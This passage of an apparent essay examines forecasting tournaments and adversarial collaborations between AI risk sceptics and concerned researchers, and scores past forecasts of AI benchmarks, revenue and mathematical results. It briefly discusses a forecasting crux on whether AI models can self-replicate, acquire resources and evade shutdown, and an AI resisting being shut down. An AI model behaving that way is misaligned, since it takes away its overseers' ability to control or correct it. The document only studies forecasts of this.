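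When the researchers asked whether either side had changed its beliefs, about 34% of respondents said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. Some in this last group said the experiments had shown when each theory holds, not which one is right. One respondent said the original contradiction was partly due to a decision their own team had made in its analysis.

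These answers are hard to take at face value. Nobody said the results favoured the other side, but five people complained that their adversaries had not changed their minds enough. Either the losers did not reply, or people read mixed results as favouring themselves. An arbiter of several collaborations suggested there had been no clear losers, because the results tended to show that both sides had exaggerated.

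Most respondents found the work harder than an ordinary project, often because of long arguments over methods. Most also rated the result above their other papers, and nobody rated it lower. When asked about personal conflict, respondents most often said there had been none. Of the 29 respondents, 27 said they would do it again, nine of them only under particular conditions.

Failed projects are almost absent from this evidence. Isch and colleagues knew of one team that had given up on a joint paper and published separately, but nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied to them. Other projects probably collapsed without a published record. The survey therefore describes completed collaborations and can't be used to estimate how likely a new one is to finish. Tetlock and Clark are also prominent supporters of the method.

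The respondents' advice is still useful. They recommend choosing adversaries who are curious about being wrong, signing an agreement at the start, almost like a contract, and including junior researchers, who have less invested in either theory. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which. Isch's team suspects that people who doubt their theory would survive a test are especially reluctant to take part, and suggests inviting the theory's less prominent supporters instead. This could matter in the dispute about methods, because LeCun and Amodei each have a company built on their own answer, and a former student of one and a former employee of the other would have less to lose.

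### The 2022 tournament

Tetlock and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute have twice brought together people who disagree about the dangers of AI. Between June and October 2022 they ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants worked alone at first, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. At the end they could read another team's reasoning. They had incentives to share persuasive arguments.

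The arguments persuaded few people. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues note that experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI. So people can expect similar progress over the next few years and still disagree widely about what it will lead to.

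Critics of the tournament had simpler explanations. One participant said that team discussions had died down over the months. Another had noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts. Outside readers suspected that many superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions.

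### The 2023 collaboration

Rosenberg's team ran a follow-up in April and May 2023 to test these explanations. They recruited 11 people, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 AI safety researchers and generalists whom they expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of this second, "concerned" group. The organisers called the first group sceptics, but *risk sceptics* is a clearer name because they doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe, which is different from doubting current methods.

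The dispute was over whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered extinction and a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

The median risk sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on a private forum and questioned outside experts. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with a member of the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The project generated about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each. They also asked for about an hour's work on four questions that were more detailed.

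The groups came to understand each other's arguments well. In a final survey, each side's summary of the other's best arguments closely matched the other side's own summary. But the forecasts barely moved. The risk sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. In odds terms, the concerned group's median fell from about 330 times the risk sceptics' to about 210 times.

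The discussions contributed little even to this convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to new government and public attention to AI, not to the other group's arguments. Some risk sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them. Their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, although their median rose.

The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar organisation would conclude that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. It was the strongest question for 49 of the 121 pairs of one risk sceptic and one concerned participant. For the median pair, learning the answer should remove about 5% of their disagreement.

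That pair was Blake, a risk sceptic who put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant who put it at 22.9% (both names are aliases). A "yes" would raise Yael's estimate to 30.5% and a "no" would lower it to 19.4%, while Blake's would move by only about 0.02 percentage points, so only a "no" would bring them closer together. Blake thought a "yes" was 15% likely and Yael 31.5%. Using a compromise of 22%, the expected gap shrinks from 22.7 points to about 21.7. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, apparently because they applied the percentage reduction in their logarithmic measure to the gap in points. Either way, most of the expected agreement comes from concerned people lowering their estimates if the dangerous abilities fail to appear.

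Each group would have learned most from a change of mind among people like its own members. For the risk sceptics, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would come to put the risk at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The second question would have widened the disagreement more than any other, by about 10% for the median pair. If the researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, but seven of the nine risk sceptics who answered would not change their estimates.

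### Capability questions and the one that has resolved

Most evidence in the dispute about methods concerns what AI systems can do, but questions about capability were poor cruxes in the 2023 project. The table shows the median forecasts on five of these questions, and each question's value of information (VOI) to the median concerned participant as a share of the maximum.

| Will AI do this by 2030? | Risk sceptics | Concerned group | VOI, concerned group |
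|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 20% | 10% | 0.29% |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 70% | 65% | 0.48% |
| Forecast better than a team of ten superforecasters | 19% | 33% | 0.20% |
| Assemble a complicated model car from instructions | 5% | 20% | 0.46% |
| Write five published academic reviews and five top-ten phone apps | 5% | 20% | 0 |

For the median risk sceptic, all five events had a VOI of zero. The sceptics thought the events were possible, and they considered success in mathematics twice as likely as the concerned group did. But they doubted catastrophe for reasons that a better theorem prover would not affect: they thought it would be very hard to kill everybody, saw no strong reason to expect an AI to want to, and trusted society to respond to early signs of danger.

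The mathematics question now has an answer. It asked whether an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list, or a Millennium Prize Problem. Alpöge's November 2026 proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis also proves the original hypothesis, which is on both lists. Marcus points out that an exceptional mathematician guided the models, but this does not change the answer, because the question requires only that someone found the key pieces of the solution by prompting an AI system. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers has the formal say, but the wording makes "no" hard to justify. By the participants' own forecasts, the news should not change the typical risk sceptic's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

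The question about forecasting may well go the same way, since specialised AI systems already match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but it specifies a contest in 2030. The questions about dangerous behaviour, including the METR one, also run until 2030, and none of them can be answered "no" before then.

### From catastrophe to methods

Neither study asked whether current methods can reach transformative capability. In 2023 both groups thought something close to it was likely by 2100. The median risk sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would by then exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The question did not specify the methods, so a firm paradigm sceptic could have given the same answer as Amodei.

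The dispute about methods did come up in the discussions. One risk sceptic, alias Gus, thought that getting beyond pattern matching would take conceptual breakthroughs. A concerned participant, alias Ume, agreed that more compute alone would not be enough, but thought that a clever combination of existing ingredients would be. Two risk sceptics said in follow-up interviews that they would revise their views on AI progress if AI could train on sensory data as people do, which resembles LeCun's argument about what a child sees. Rosenberg and colleagues did not turn any of these remarks into a forecasting question about methods.

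People can summarise each other's arguments accurately and still disagree, and this is the finding most likely to carry over. Paradigm sceptics and scaling advocates have been reading each other for years, so another exchange of arguments will probably change little. The groups in 2023 also differed over what counts as evidence. The concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the risk sceptics thought such arguments usually fail in a complicated world. A similar difference may separate someone who extrapolates a scaling law from someone who first wants to see a system hold a job.

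The cruxes' low scores apply less well to a collaboration on methods. The catastrophe question ran to 2100 and the cruxes only to 2030, and people who start with a probability near zero have little room to move. The sample question ends in 2035, many people would give it a probability well away from zero, and it is about capability, so tests of capability should matter more. Still, the jobs question in the previous section removed 55% of a disagreement using invented numbers, and the best real crux removed about a tenth as much. A collaboration on methods should plan for several cruxes and ask for forecasts on combinations of them, which the 2023 project did not do.

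The 2023 project also ended before any test had produced a result. Kahneman's protocol has the sides run an experiment and then react to it, but these participants could only exchange arguments and wait for 2030. Their failure to converge is therefore weak evidence about how they would respond to results. In the dispute about methods, some informative tests, like the one with the business plans, take only weeks, so the sides can find out early whether anyone changes their mind as promised.

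After the first result, an arbiter should compare how much each person changed their estimate with how much they had said they would. Concerned participants often expected that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, yet within two months some of them had cited policymakers' attention as a reason for changing theirs. The arbiter should also insist that participants spend about an hour on each forecast, because the time they spend affects their estimates. In quick forecasts, the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was 37%, assuming AI had caused two disasters, the second larger than the first. When they spent about an hour on almost the same question, it was 17%, below their starting point.

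The two sides may also imagine different events when they read the same words. When asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may think of a system that defies governments, and an unworried one of some harmless case that technically qualifies. Similarly, for "learns a new job", the sceptic might picture a model that follows a detailed manual, and the advocate one that picks up the work by watching colleagues. The two sides can prevent this by writing out two or three borderline cases and saying in advance how each would count.

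### Exchanges closer to the dispute about methods

Some people on opposite sides have discussed AI progress more directly, though with less structure. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* is a conversation between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who takes rapid progress seriously. They discuss Narayanan's idea that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. He argues that a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to encounter failures in real conditions before it can learn from them, so developers must wait for that data, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. Cotra suggests that training in simulation, or systems that are better at learning in general, might get around the limit.

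This is partly a dispute about methods. The limit hardly matters if a system can take up an unfamiliar occupation after little experience, but more laboratory compute will not be enough if every occupation requires its own long record of failures. The exchange is hard to use as a source of cruxes, however. *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, a reader's attempt at a summary, describes how difficult it was to break the discussion into separate statements and suggests that Narayanan prefers to keep claims in their context. An arbiter could have asked both speakers to agree on a statement with a date, for example about how many months of real use a general-purpose agent will need before it books complicated trips as reliably as a travel agent.

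Cotra had already taken part in *AI Timelines*, a 2023 written dialogue with Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. One of its main subjects was *transfer learning*, or how well a system applies what it learned on one task to another, such as a new genre of video game. Neither Cotra nor Erdil expected it to improve much within a few years. This was a leading reason Erdil doubted that AI would greatly speed up the economy or AI research. Cotra thought developers could still speed up AI research by training systems directly for that work.

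Transfer learning was important to their disagreement but a poor crux for reducing it, because they expected the same answer. The better question is whether a system that transfers poorly can still accelerate research if its developers train it for research. A commenter on the dialogue later wrote that Kokotajlo and others had repeated this kind of exercise several times and that participants found it valuable, but was unsure how many had changed their minds.

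*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) is the most prominent joint statement. It opens with their disagreement. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Kapoor and Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect gradual improvement.

The five nevertheless agreed on a good deal. Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI systems may still be failing at routine real-world tasks in 2029, and that the technology's economic impact will be comparable to that of the internet. They regard the alignment problem as unsolved and think AI should not control critical systems on its own. They also want developers to be transparent and accept independent audits, and want to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without monitoring.

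A statement like this is valuable because it shows readers that the teams agree on points where they seemed to disagree, and it lets governments act on the shared points without waiting for either team to win. But it is unlikely to bring the teams closer together, because both have already allowed for outcomes such as AI still failing at routine tasks in 2029. An adversarial collaboration needs events that one team considers likely and the other does not.

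Such events should be easy to find, because the teams have written at length about their differences. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the *AI 2027* side, argues against six of the other team's theses. Two concern how fast and how far capabilities can grow: that progress has strict speed limits, and that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible. The others are about how slowly advanced AI will spread, whether people can control AI without aligning it, and which risks deserve preparation. A collaboration on methods could start with the speed limits and set aside the spread of AI, which is a separate dispute.

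The obstacle may be a lack of mutual understanding, not only a shortage of questions. Kapoor and Narayanan's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* has sections on why a middle ground between the two essays is hard to find and on how hard it is to understand one worldview while committed to another. The participants in 2023 could summarise each other's arguments, but Rosenberg's team allows that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer. One way to test for it would be to have each side forecast the other's answers to new questions. A sceptic who understands the advocate this well should be able to predict roughly what probability she will give to an event they have never discussed.

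### Help from AI

A collaboration takes a lot of work before anyone collects data, and language models can do some of it. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a case from psychology. People shown a display of faces tend to overestimate the percentage that belong to a minority. Two camps disagreed about whether the error grows when the group is also a minority in the viewer's own community.

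Language models extracted the competing claims, organised them and proposed initial experiments. The researchers, who included members of both camps, refined these into two experiments and registered the plans in advance. They varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. Participants overestimated minorities, and more so when the faces belonged to a minority in their own community. After seeing the results, the two camps moved closer in their confidence in the key hypotheses.

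Mellers and colleagues did not compare this project with one that did not use AI, so we cannot tell how much the models contributed to the agreement. The camps also had a narrow question that two experiments could answer, which may have helped more than the models did. The podcast analysis in *Why They Disagree* makes a debate easier for onlookers to follow, but it does not try to reconcile the two sides.

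Mellers's team suggests that an AI tool can also act as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer, but that would be difficult in a dispute about language models. LeCun could reasonably object if a model from a company committed to scaling summarised his case, because whether such a model understands an argument is closely related to the disagreement itself. The two sides could let a model draft the list of claims and suggest experiments, as long as each side corrects the summary of its own position and a human arbiter keeps the record of predictions.

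## Scoring the forecasts made in tournaments and surveys

An adversarial collaboration started today will take years to produce some of its answers, but many forecasts of AI progress from earlier tournaments and surveys can already be scored. The scores show which groups anticipated recent progress. They are harder to apply to the dispute about methods, because the organisers grouped people by profession, forecasting record or expected date of human-level AI, and rarely by whether they thought current methods would suffice.

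### Fair comparisons

Two groups' average scores are comparable only on questions that both answered. Someone who gives 95% to ten near-certainties, all of which happen, has a Brier score of 0.0025. Someone who gives 70% to the right answer on each of ten difficult questions has a worse score, 0.09, but may know far more.

The forecasts being compared also have to date from the same time. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest ran a survey in which people forecast AI's results for the end of that year. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3, and the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% to 24%. Kokotajlo, who answered before the announcement, came 41st out of 413 on the leaderboard (top 10%), according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Among the 138 people who answered before o3, which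 is the fairer comparison, he came eighth (top 6%).

A score also needs a baseline, a rule that takes no judgement to apply. The simplest one predicts that nothing will change. *Trend extrapolation* predicts that the recent rate of change will continue, but the evaluator has to choose a scale. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 10% to 20% in a year. On a straight line, it reaches 30% after another year and 40% after two. If the odds of a correct answer keep growing by the same factor instead, it reaches 36% and then 56%. The evaluator should fix the scale before seeing the outcome, to avoid choosing one that makes the baseline look better or worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, blames the choice of scale for some of his own low forecasts as a LEAP panellist. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large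 a step as one from 10% to 20%.

Outcomes in AI tend to move together. The research group Epoch AI points out that scores on the five benchmarks in AI Digest's survey are correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability. Someone who correctly expected a fast year has therefore made roughly one correct forecast, not five. As a rule of thumb, *n* outcomes with an average correlation of ρ carry about as much information as *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent ones, so five benchmarks with a correlation of 0.6 count as about one and a half.

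### The 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks and contests, and AI did better on all four than most participants had expected. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

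| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
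| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The experts did better, but neither group did well. Someone who had given each outcome a 50% chance would have beaten both.

If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 in the experts' favour. If all four had a single cause, such as faster general progress than people expected, they would count as one question, with a typical ratio of 2.8. If the correlation between outcomes were 0.6, the combined ratio would be a little over 4, which is a reason to prefer the experts' forecasts of AI benchmarks, but a much weaker one than a ratio of 65 would be.

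Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks before. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023, and Sarma and colleagues report that the results fell in the far upper tail of what AI experts and superforecasters had predicted. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated the scores the most, and their forecasts were still too low in the second year, when those of machine learning researchers had improved. Participants in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes also underestimated benchmark progress, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy.

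In the 2022 tournament, however, participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts were further off on both questions because they expected faster progress. Different experts answered the AI and climate questions, but the pattern suggests that specialists may expect faster progress in their own field than others do. That tendency makes their forecasts more accurate when the field moves quickly. To test whether a scaling advocate has insight or just a habit of predicting fast progress, an evaluator needs some questions on which the advocate predicts slow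 progress.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts by about one standard deviation.

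Individual forecasters did not beat either baseline. Even the median forecasts showed only weak signs of beating the no-change rule, and no signs of beating trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The result therefore doesn't show that either rule would do as well on AI, where a no-change rule would have failed to predict the Olympiad gold.

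The organisers had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run views to trust, but its correlations with estimates of the various risks up to 2100 were all close to zero. A strong link is unlikely, but a modest one may have gone unnoticed, because a correlation weaker than about 0.15 is hard to tell from zero with 169 people, and 38 questions measure each person's skill imprecisely.

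More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by a factor of 9, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09, because both groups thought "no" very likely.

### AI Digest's survey for 2025

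AI Digest recruited most of its 421 forecasters through social media and its newsletter. About 73% of them claimed some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. These dates are much closer to the scaling maximalists' dates than those given by the researchers in Grace and colleagues' surveys.

Epoch AI and the organisers analysed the forecasts. The benchmarks' starting values in the table are from after o3. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 is a baseline that human experts set.

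| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
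| Americans who name computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters beat the no-change rule on every benchmark, but only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified, where they missed by 7 points and the rule missed by 9. Their worst miss was on Cybench. Based on the few dozen written explanations, Epoch AI guesses that some forecasters called the test hard without extrapolating its trend. Others expected companies not to publicize high scores that might suggest an ability to carry out cyberattacks.

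They did less well outside the benchmarks. On public concern, the no-change rule beat them easily. Their revenue forecast was barely half the true figure, partly because the starting value included an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many people also expected revenue to double or triple, when it grew by a factor of about 4.8. Even tripling the correct total gives $19.2 billion, which is well below the true figure.

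The survey also covered OpenAI's ratings of the risks from its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three rose, so these forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge forecasters by, especially when OpenAI sets the ratings itself. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before the year ended, so that question had no answer.

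The podcaster Patel has written that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. The benchmark results fit the first claim, but the revenue figures count against the second, since even this unusually optimistic group's revenue forecast was much too low.

### Why short and long timelines scored alike

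Epoch AI compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. Those who expected it later scored slightly better, but the difference was not significant.

This is partly because no single bias helped on every benchmark. People with early dates tended to forecast higher scores, which helped on Cybench and OSWorld and hurt on SWE-bench Verified. At the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Larsen did worst on RE-Bench and their colleague Jonas Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, in each case because they expected too much progress. All three still finished in the top 10%, with particularly good forecasts on Cybench and public concern.

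A more important reason is that people can have long timelines without expecting slow gains on benchmarks, because they may doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median date for AGI was then about 2031, and Erdil, who has publicly argued that it is decades away. One crucial disagreement between them is over how much benchmark scores reflect progress towards human-level AI. If two such people both forecast 40% on FrontierMath, the actual score of 40.7% makes both forecasts accurate but doesn't help resolve their disagreement.

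The forecasters were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2030. Those who expected a later date were about as accurate as the rest. This undermines the inference from the forecasters' accuracy that the world is on track for 2030, which the AI Futures Project itself calls naive, because the same reasoning would support the later dates too.

The result also doesn't show how paradigm sceptics would have done, because many of them would consider most of the "long timeline" group's dates soon. Half the forecasters named a date by 2030 and 90% named one by 2040, so about four fifths of that group expected high-level machine intelligence between 2031 and 2040.

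### LEAP's forecasts so far

Most of LEAP's questions are still open, and scoring the forecasts early overstates the share that were too low. A forecast of a benchmark's best score by the end of 2026 can prove too low in April, but it cannot prove too high until the year is over. Todd scored LEAP forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. He also mentions that his own forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out too high, but that error could not yet be counted.

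Some of the underestimates are too large for this bias to matter much. In August 2025 or soon after, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's forecasters, who had answered months earlier, got the end-of-2025 score almost exactly right. When the panel discussed mathematics in 2025, models had solved less than 10% of the problems in the benchmark's hardest tier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on a revised version of that tier.

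Todd's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, was also well above average at 23% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% a year before that deadline. Medians don't show how much the panel disagreed, however. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on the test's hard problems by 2030.

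The panel came closer on AI's use in the economy. Most members expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. They were also right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Revenue again grew faster than people expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

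#### The 80% time horizon

In Wave 8, panellists forecast the longest *time horizon* at 80% reliability that an AI would achieve by the end of 2026. This is the length of the software tasks that an AI completes 80% of the time in METR's tests, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

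Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months. A doubling every four months, roughly the trend in METR's earlier chart, would have given 6.4 hours. Todd forecast 6 hours. Everyone could have extrapolated the trend, but the typical panellist forecast well below it.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, describes METR's 20 November update, which found that leading models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this task length doubles every 3.6 months. The article does not state the success rate. If a week is the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would have to be less than a twelfth as long for the experts' median not to be too low. The medians were almost certainly too low, but by how much is uncertain. METR warned in May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements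 above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then used. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

Superforecasters were less cautious than the other groups this time. They expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2028, while experts expected it by 2030 and the public by 2037. Extending the four-month trend from the Mythos result gives a date around the end of October 2026.

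#### The Millennium Prize question

LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems is much closer to the dispute about methods. Panellists answered it in August and September 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median forecasts as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median date for AI to solve such a problem was about 2054.

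In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the next day independent mathematicians confirmed that several proof checkers accepted it (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The event happened before the earliest of LEAP's three dates.

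The medians therefore have Brier scores of 0.81 for 2027, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040. Adding these up as three separate results would be a mistake, since one early solution settles all three questions. The 60% forecast for 2040 was on the right side of 50%, but it makes the panel look more accurate than it was, because the panel had placed most of that probability in the 2030s.

The prize rules complicate the formal scoring because they require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award. Many panellists with low forecasts thought this made a "yes" by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, whatever AI could do. Such a panellist could have expected the proof and still given 5%. The organisers should separate forecasts based on the rules from those based on doubts about AI.

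The panellists' explanations make this separation possible, and they often differ over whether current methods are enough. Most panellists who gave high forecasts thought incremental improvements to language models would be enough, especially with tools such as Lean and human collaborators. Those who gave low forecasts often argued that the current paradigm could not do such work. Some thought it would require "entirely new architectures", including hybrids with symbolic reasoning, and others doubted that a pattern-matching system could be creative enough. The more optimistic panellists cited Olympiad gold medals and a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems.

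For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave a probability of at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Anyone in the upper quarter therefore gave the outcome at least 5 times the probability that anyone in the lower quarter did. The outcome must favour one camp over the other by a smaller factor, because some of the low forecasts reflected the prize rules or the slow history of the problems, only one of which had been solved in 25 years, rather than doubts about current methods. Still, people who thought that current methods could not do this were wrong, since a language model that uses a proof checker counts as a product of current methods under the rules of the sample question.

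A sceptic can defend their view by citing the exception that LeCun and Marcus make for fields where a computer can check the answer. But one panellist with a low forecast expected a limit within mathematics itself, doubting that reinforcement learning could take models beyond human experts because somebody has to create the problems and a way to grade the answers. Todd, who is not a sceptic, made a similar mistake. He gave only a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights.

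### Forecasting groups and the two camps

The AI experts forecast AI benchmarks better than the superforecasters did, but this doesn't show that scaling advocates forecast better than paradigm sceptics, because the two groups don't match the two sides of that dispute. Superforecasters qualified mostly on geopolitical questions, where predicting little change is usually right, and they can carry that habit into AI without any opinion about neural networks. AI experts may well doubt that scaling is enough, as most of AAAI's respondents did. A group of experts with that mix of views could beat the superforecasters on every benchmark even though most of its members were sceptics.

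The scores are better evidence about whether AI will keep improving than about whether the improvements will be enough for transformative capability. Sceptics who expected progress to stall by 2025 or 2026 have lost credibility, because benchmark scores and time horizons kept rising, often faster than the median forecast. Those who expected the gains to continue without producing transformative capability have lost very little, except where they said a specific achievement, such as solving a Millennium Prize Problem, was out of reach.

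Organisers could make the next round of scores directly relevant to the dispute by asking every participant for a probability of outcome A alongside the short-range forecasts. They could then compare the scores of people who gave it less than 20% with those of people who gave it more than 60%. The Forecasting Research Institute plans something similar for LEAP. It wants to identify the panellists who were most accurate on questions like the one about LiveCodeBench Pro and see what they believe about other topics.

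Such a comparison needs many questions. Suppose that one camp's log score is better by 0.1 per question on average, and that the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 across questions. It then takes about 100 independent questions for the average difference to be two standard errors above zero. If outcomes in the same year have a correlation of 0.6, even a thousand benchmarks from that year provide less information than two independent questions, so the questions have to come from different years and from fields whose outcomes are not closely correlated. AI Digest has repeated its survey for 2026, with questions on revenue and public opinion as well as benchmarks. The survey closed on 25 January, and its forecasts run to the end of December.

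## Checking public predictions and bets by sceptics and scaling advocates

Few of the people who lead the public dispute have been scored in forecasting tournaments. Marcus, LeCun and Amodei made most of their predictions in essays and interviews, usually without a probability and often without a deadline. Each camp remembers the other's failures better than its own, so a fair check has to judge everyone by the same rules.

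### Rules for scoring a statement

A scorer should start from the speaker's own words, because retellings change them. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that after a year it might be writing practically all of it. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that people often misread the second statement as an unhedged prediction. Sceptics can be misreported too. In a published summary of Big Technology Podcast's *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?* (2025), LeCun argues that language models cannot make scientific discoveries. The mathematical results of 2026 make that claim easy to mark wrong, but the summary is not in his words, so a scorer would have to check the recording first.

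The scorer then writes down what would make the statement right, before looking at what happened. Each hedging word also needs a probability, which must be the same for both camps. Suppose "may" and "perhaps" count as 30%, "probably" as 70% and an unhedged statement as 95%. If the event does not happen, the Brier scores are 0.09, 0.49 and 0.90.

Judging a forecaster's accuracy requires counting correct predictions as well as wrong ones. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) is a collection of bad calls, so it can't show how accurate anyone is. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and a sceptic about AI hype, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review it every year. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) is his seventh review. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial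 hits and 23 misses.

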